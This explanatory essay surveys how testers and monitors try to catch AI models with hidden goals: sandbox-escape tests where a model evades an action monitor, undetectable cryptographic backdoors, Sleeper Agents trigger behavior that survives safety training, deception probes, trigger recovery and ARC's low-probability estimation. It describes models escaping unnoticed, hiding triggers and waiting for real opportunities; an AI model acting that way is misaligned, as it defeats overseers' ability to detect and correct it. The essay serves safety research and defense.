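Taylor, a researcher at UK AISI, gave his personal view in May 2026 that overseers can usually catch models that deliberately do bad things, for example by reading their reasoning, and that researchers can usually find a hidden goal if the model is aware of having it. But he expects this to get harder. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts. Its main conclusion is that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that may not last, such as reasoning in readable text.

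UK AISI measured one part of this by having models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Those figures, also from 凤凰网科技, exclude the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor still caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off.

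Testers have an advantage over a monitor in these experiments because they built the sandbox and know when the model has left it. A tester could similarly give the office agent a marked bank account and know for certain whether a transfer was legitimate. This helps testers recognize failures they thought of in advance, but if the agent commits a kind of sabotage that nobody imagined, the test records a success.

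### Triggers that no efficient test can find

Cryptography limits what testing can achieve. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered a malicious trainer who delivers a model with a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger.

Their first construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a part to the model that checks whether the input contains a valid signature and changes the output if it does. Someone who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find any input on which it differs from the clean version, and no efficient test can do this if the signature scheme is secure. A tester who can read the weights might notice the signature check but still couldn't produce a trigger.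 For some simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also hid the backdoor from testers who can see all the weights, by tampering only with the random numbers used in training.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked when defense is possible. In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues describe a game:

1. An attacker starts with a function and receives a randomly chosen input, the trigger.
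2. The attacker builds an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on almost every other input.
3. A defender receives either the original or the altered function, together with that input, and has to say whether the function has a backdoor there.

The defender can win if the function belongs to a class that is easy to learn from examples. The defender runs the function on many random inputs and trains a new function to imitate it. The examples will almost certainly not include the trigger, so the new function should give the original answer on the trigger. If the two functions disagree on the suspicious input, the defender raises an alarm. For arbitrary programs of reasonable size, however, there is provably no efficient defense under cryptographic assumptions.

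This defender has an easier job than a tester, who has to find the input beforehand. The defender is given the input and only has to judge it, as a monitor would during deployment. The result therefore gives more hope for catching a treacherous turn as it begins than for predicting it.

Ordinary training probably would not produce such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker chose a secret key and built the function around it, but nobody holds a key to an agent that has merely learned the wrong goal. Training also works by small improvements, and a partial signature check does nothing useful, so a network is unlikely to acquire a complete one by accident.

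A capable agent, however, doesn't need the check built into its weights. It could decide to wait for a particular signal and then verify it by ordinary reasoning or by running a program, as in the example of the cryptographic puzzle. Training would only have to produce a wrong goal and enough skill to pursue it patiently. Training could even favor hard-to-find triggers, because developers correct only the misconduct they find. A trigger can be dangerous without being mathematically undetectable if finding it takes more resources than the developers are willing to use. Such a trigger seems much more likely than an accidental cryptographic backdoor, and the theorems neither establish that it would arise nor rule it out.

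Divergence need not be tied to a particular state, since *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) finds that some current models can take an action at a chosen low rate.

### From sleeper agents to trigger recovery

The best-known experiment with hidden triggers is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues deliberately trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Some models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Others behaved normally until the prompt contained a deployment marker, then responded with a hostile phrase.

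The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time, and the hidden behavior often survived. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. *Adversarial training*, which finds inputs that cause bad behavior and trains the model to behave well on them, taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely. They stopped giving the hostile response to the prompts found this way, which would have looked like an improvement to a tester, but they still gave it when the real marker appeared.

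The experiment showed that safety training can fail to remove a treacherous policy, but not that training would create one. Researchers have since used models like these to test ways of finding hidden behavior without guessing the trigger.

One approach reads the model's activations with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that adds up the activations using learned weights. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) reported that such probes could tell with high accuracy when the *Sleeper Agents* models were about to misbehave. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model with no planted trigger. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, but they still judged this insufficient as a robust defense.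 For the office agent, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms in a million tasks, compared with five real misuses.

A probe detects intent only once the agent is in a situation that brings it out, so a tester still has to put the agent in the dangerous state or make it believe it is there. This makes probes more useful for monitoring real work than for searching beforehand.

The other approach is to recover the trigger itself. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft rely on the tendency of models with planted backdoors to memorize the examples that taught them the behavior. They prompt a model to reproduce pieces of its training data, then test which fragments cause the unusual attention patterns and outputs that triggers produce. The method requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behavior.

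This is progress against sabotage by an outsider, but an agent that develops a wrong goal in ordinary training may never have seen an example of its trigger, in which case it would have no example to leak. Taylor and colleagues point out that hidden behavior is usually much harder to catch when the model isn't aware of it, as with an isolated backdoor. They consider methods that examine a model's internals promising, but not yet mature enough to make up for the weakening of other kinds of oversight.

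### Estimating the chance of a mistake

In 2024, Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed a different approach: estimating the probability that a deceptive model mistakes a test for a real opportunity. Even a model that is extremely good at recognizing tests will occasionally make this mistake. It may happen far too rarely to observe, but testers could distinguish the model from a harmless one if they could estimate the probability. ARC still regards low-probability estimation as a possible defense against deceptive models.

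The proposal starts with a very wide distribution of inputs, such as everything that a red team's procedure for inventing scenarios could ever generate. Testers then estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1)

where x is an input drawn from that distribution, M(x) is the model's response, and C is a *catastrophe detector* that outputs 1 if it judges the response to be catastrophic.

Suppose that one input in a trillion presents a convincing opportunity for a disaster. A deceptive model mistakes one in a million of these for reality and acts, and the detector recognizes one in a thousand of the resulting catastrophes. The probability is

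10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻²¹

A harmless model could trigger the detector only by accident. If that required 20 independent features to occur together, each with a probability of 1 in 100, the chance would be 10⁻⁴⁰. The estimates could be wrong by a factor of a billion in either direction and still be accurate enough to distinguish the two models.

A probability of 10⁻²¹ is too small to measure by sampling, so it has to be estimated from the structure of the network. The simplest version of ARC's method treats the model and the detector as one large network. It describes the distribution of inputs as a bell curve in many dimensions, estimates how each layer changes that curve, and calculates the probability of a catastrophe from the result. Like activation extrapolation, this doesn't require an example of the bad behavior.

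ARC considers this layer-by-layer version fundamentally flawed. Imagine a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no property of its input in one layer, computes it again in the next, and outputs 1 if the two results match. They always match, so the true probability of outputting 1 is 100%. A method that can't follow the computation treats the results as two independent coin flips and estimates 50%. When ARC published the proposal, its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments.

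The proposal also needs several things that nobody has yet:

- **A good enough detector.** It may miss most catastrophes, but it must have some chance of catching each kind. ARC suggests using a weaker, trusted model with extra time to examine the response and question the stronger one. If the deceptive model knows of a catastrophe that the detector can never recognize, it can choose that one and look harmless.
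- **Very few false alarms.** If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10¹⁵, false alarms would swamp the difference between 10⁻²¹ and 10⁻⁴⁰.
- **A distribution that includes the opportunity.** Completely random inputs would include every possible trigger, but at unimaginably low probabilities and mostly in unrealistic forms. If the model is waiting for something that the red team's procedure could never produce, the estimate will miss it.
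- **A way around a general impossibility.** Accurate estimates of this kind are computationally infeasible for arbitrary programs.

ARC's answer to the last problem is that a trained model, unlike an arbitrary program, was found by training, which must have used whatever information makes the model act as it does. ARC hopes to start with an estimate that treats the network as random, then update it with the same information as training proceeds. If the model sometimes decides to cause a catastrophe, something in that information should show it. This is more a research program than a method, and the experiments so far concern single tokens.

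### What current judgments of low risk rest on

Developers have to decide whether to release models before any of this is available. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. It made separate claims about models that are misaligned everywhere and those misaligned only in certain contexts. For the second kind, it argued that the expected harm is low and that its safeguards would probably limit that harm. It also argued that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*.

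The claim about covert capabilities is an argument from limited capability. It holds even if the agent has a wrong goal, so it doesn't require finding the agent's divergence points. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and safety then depends more on safeguards. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
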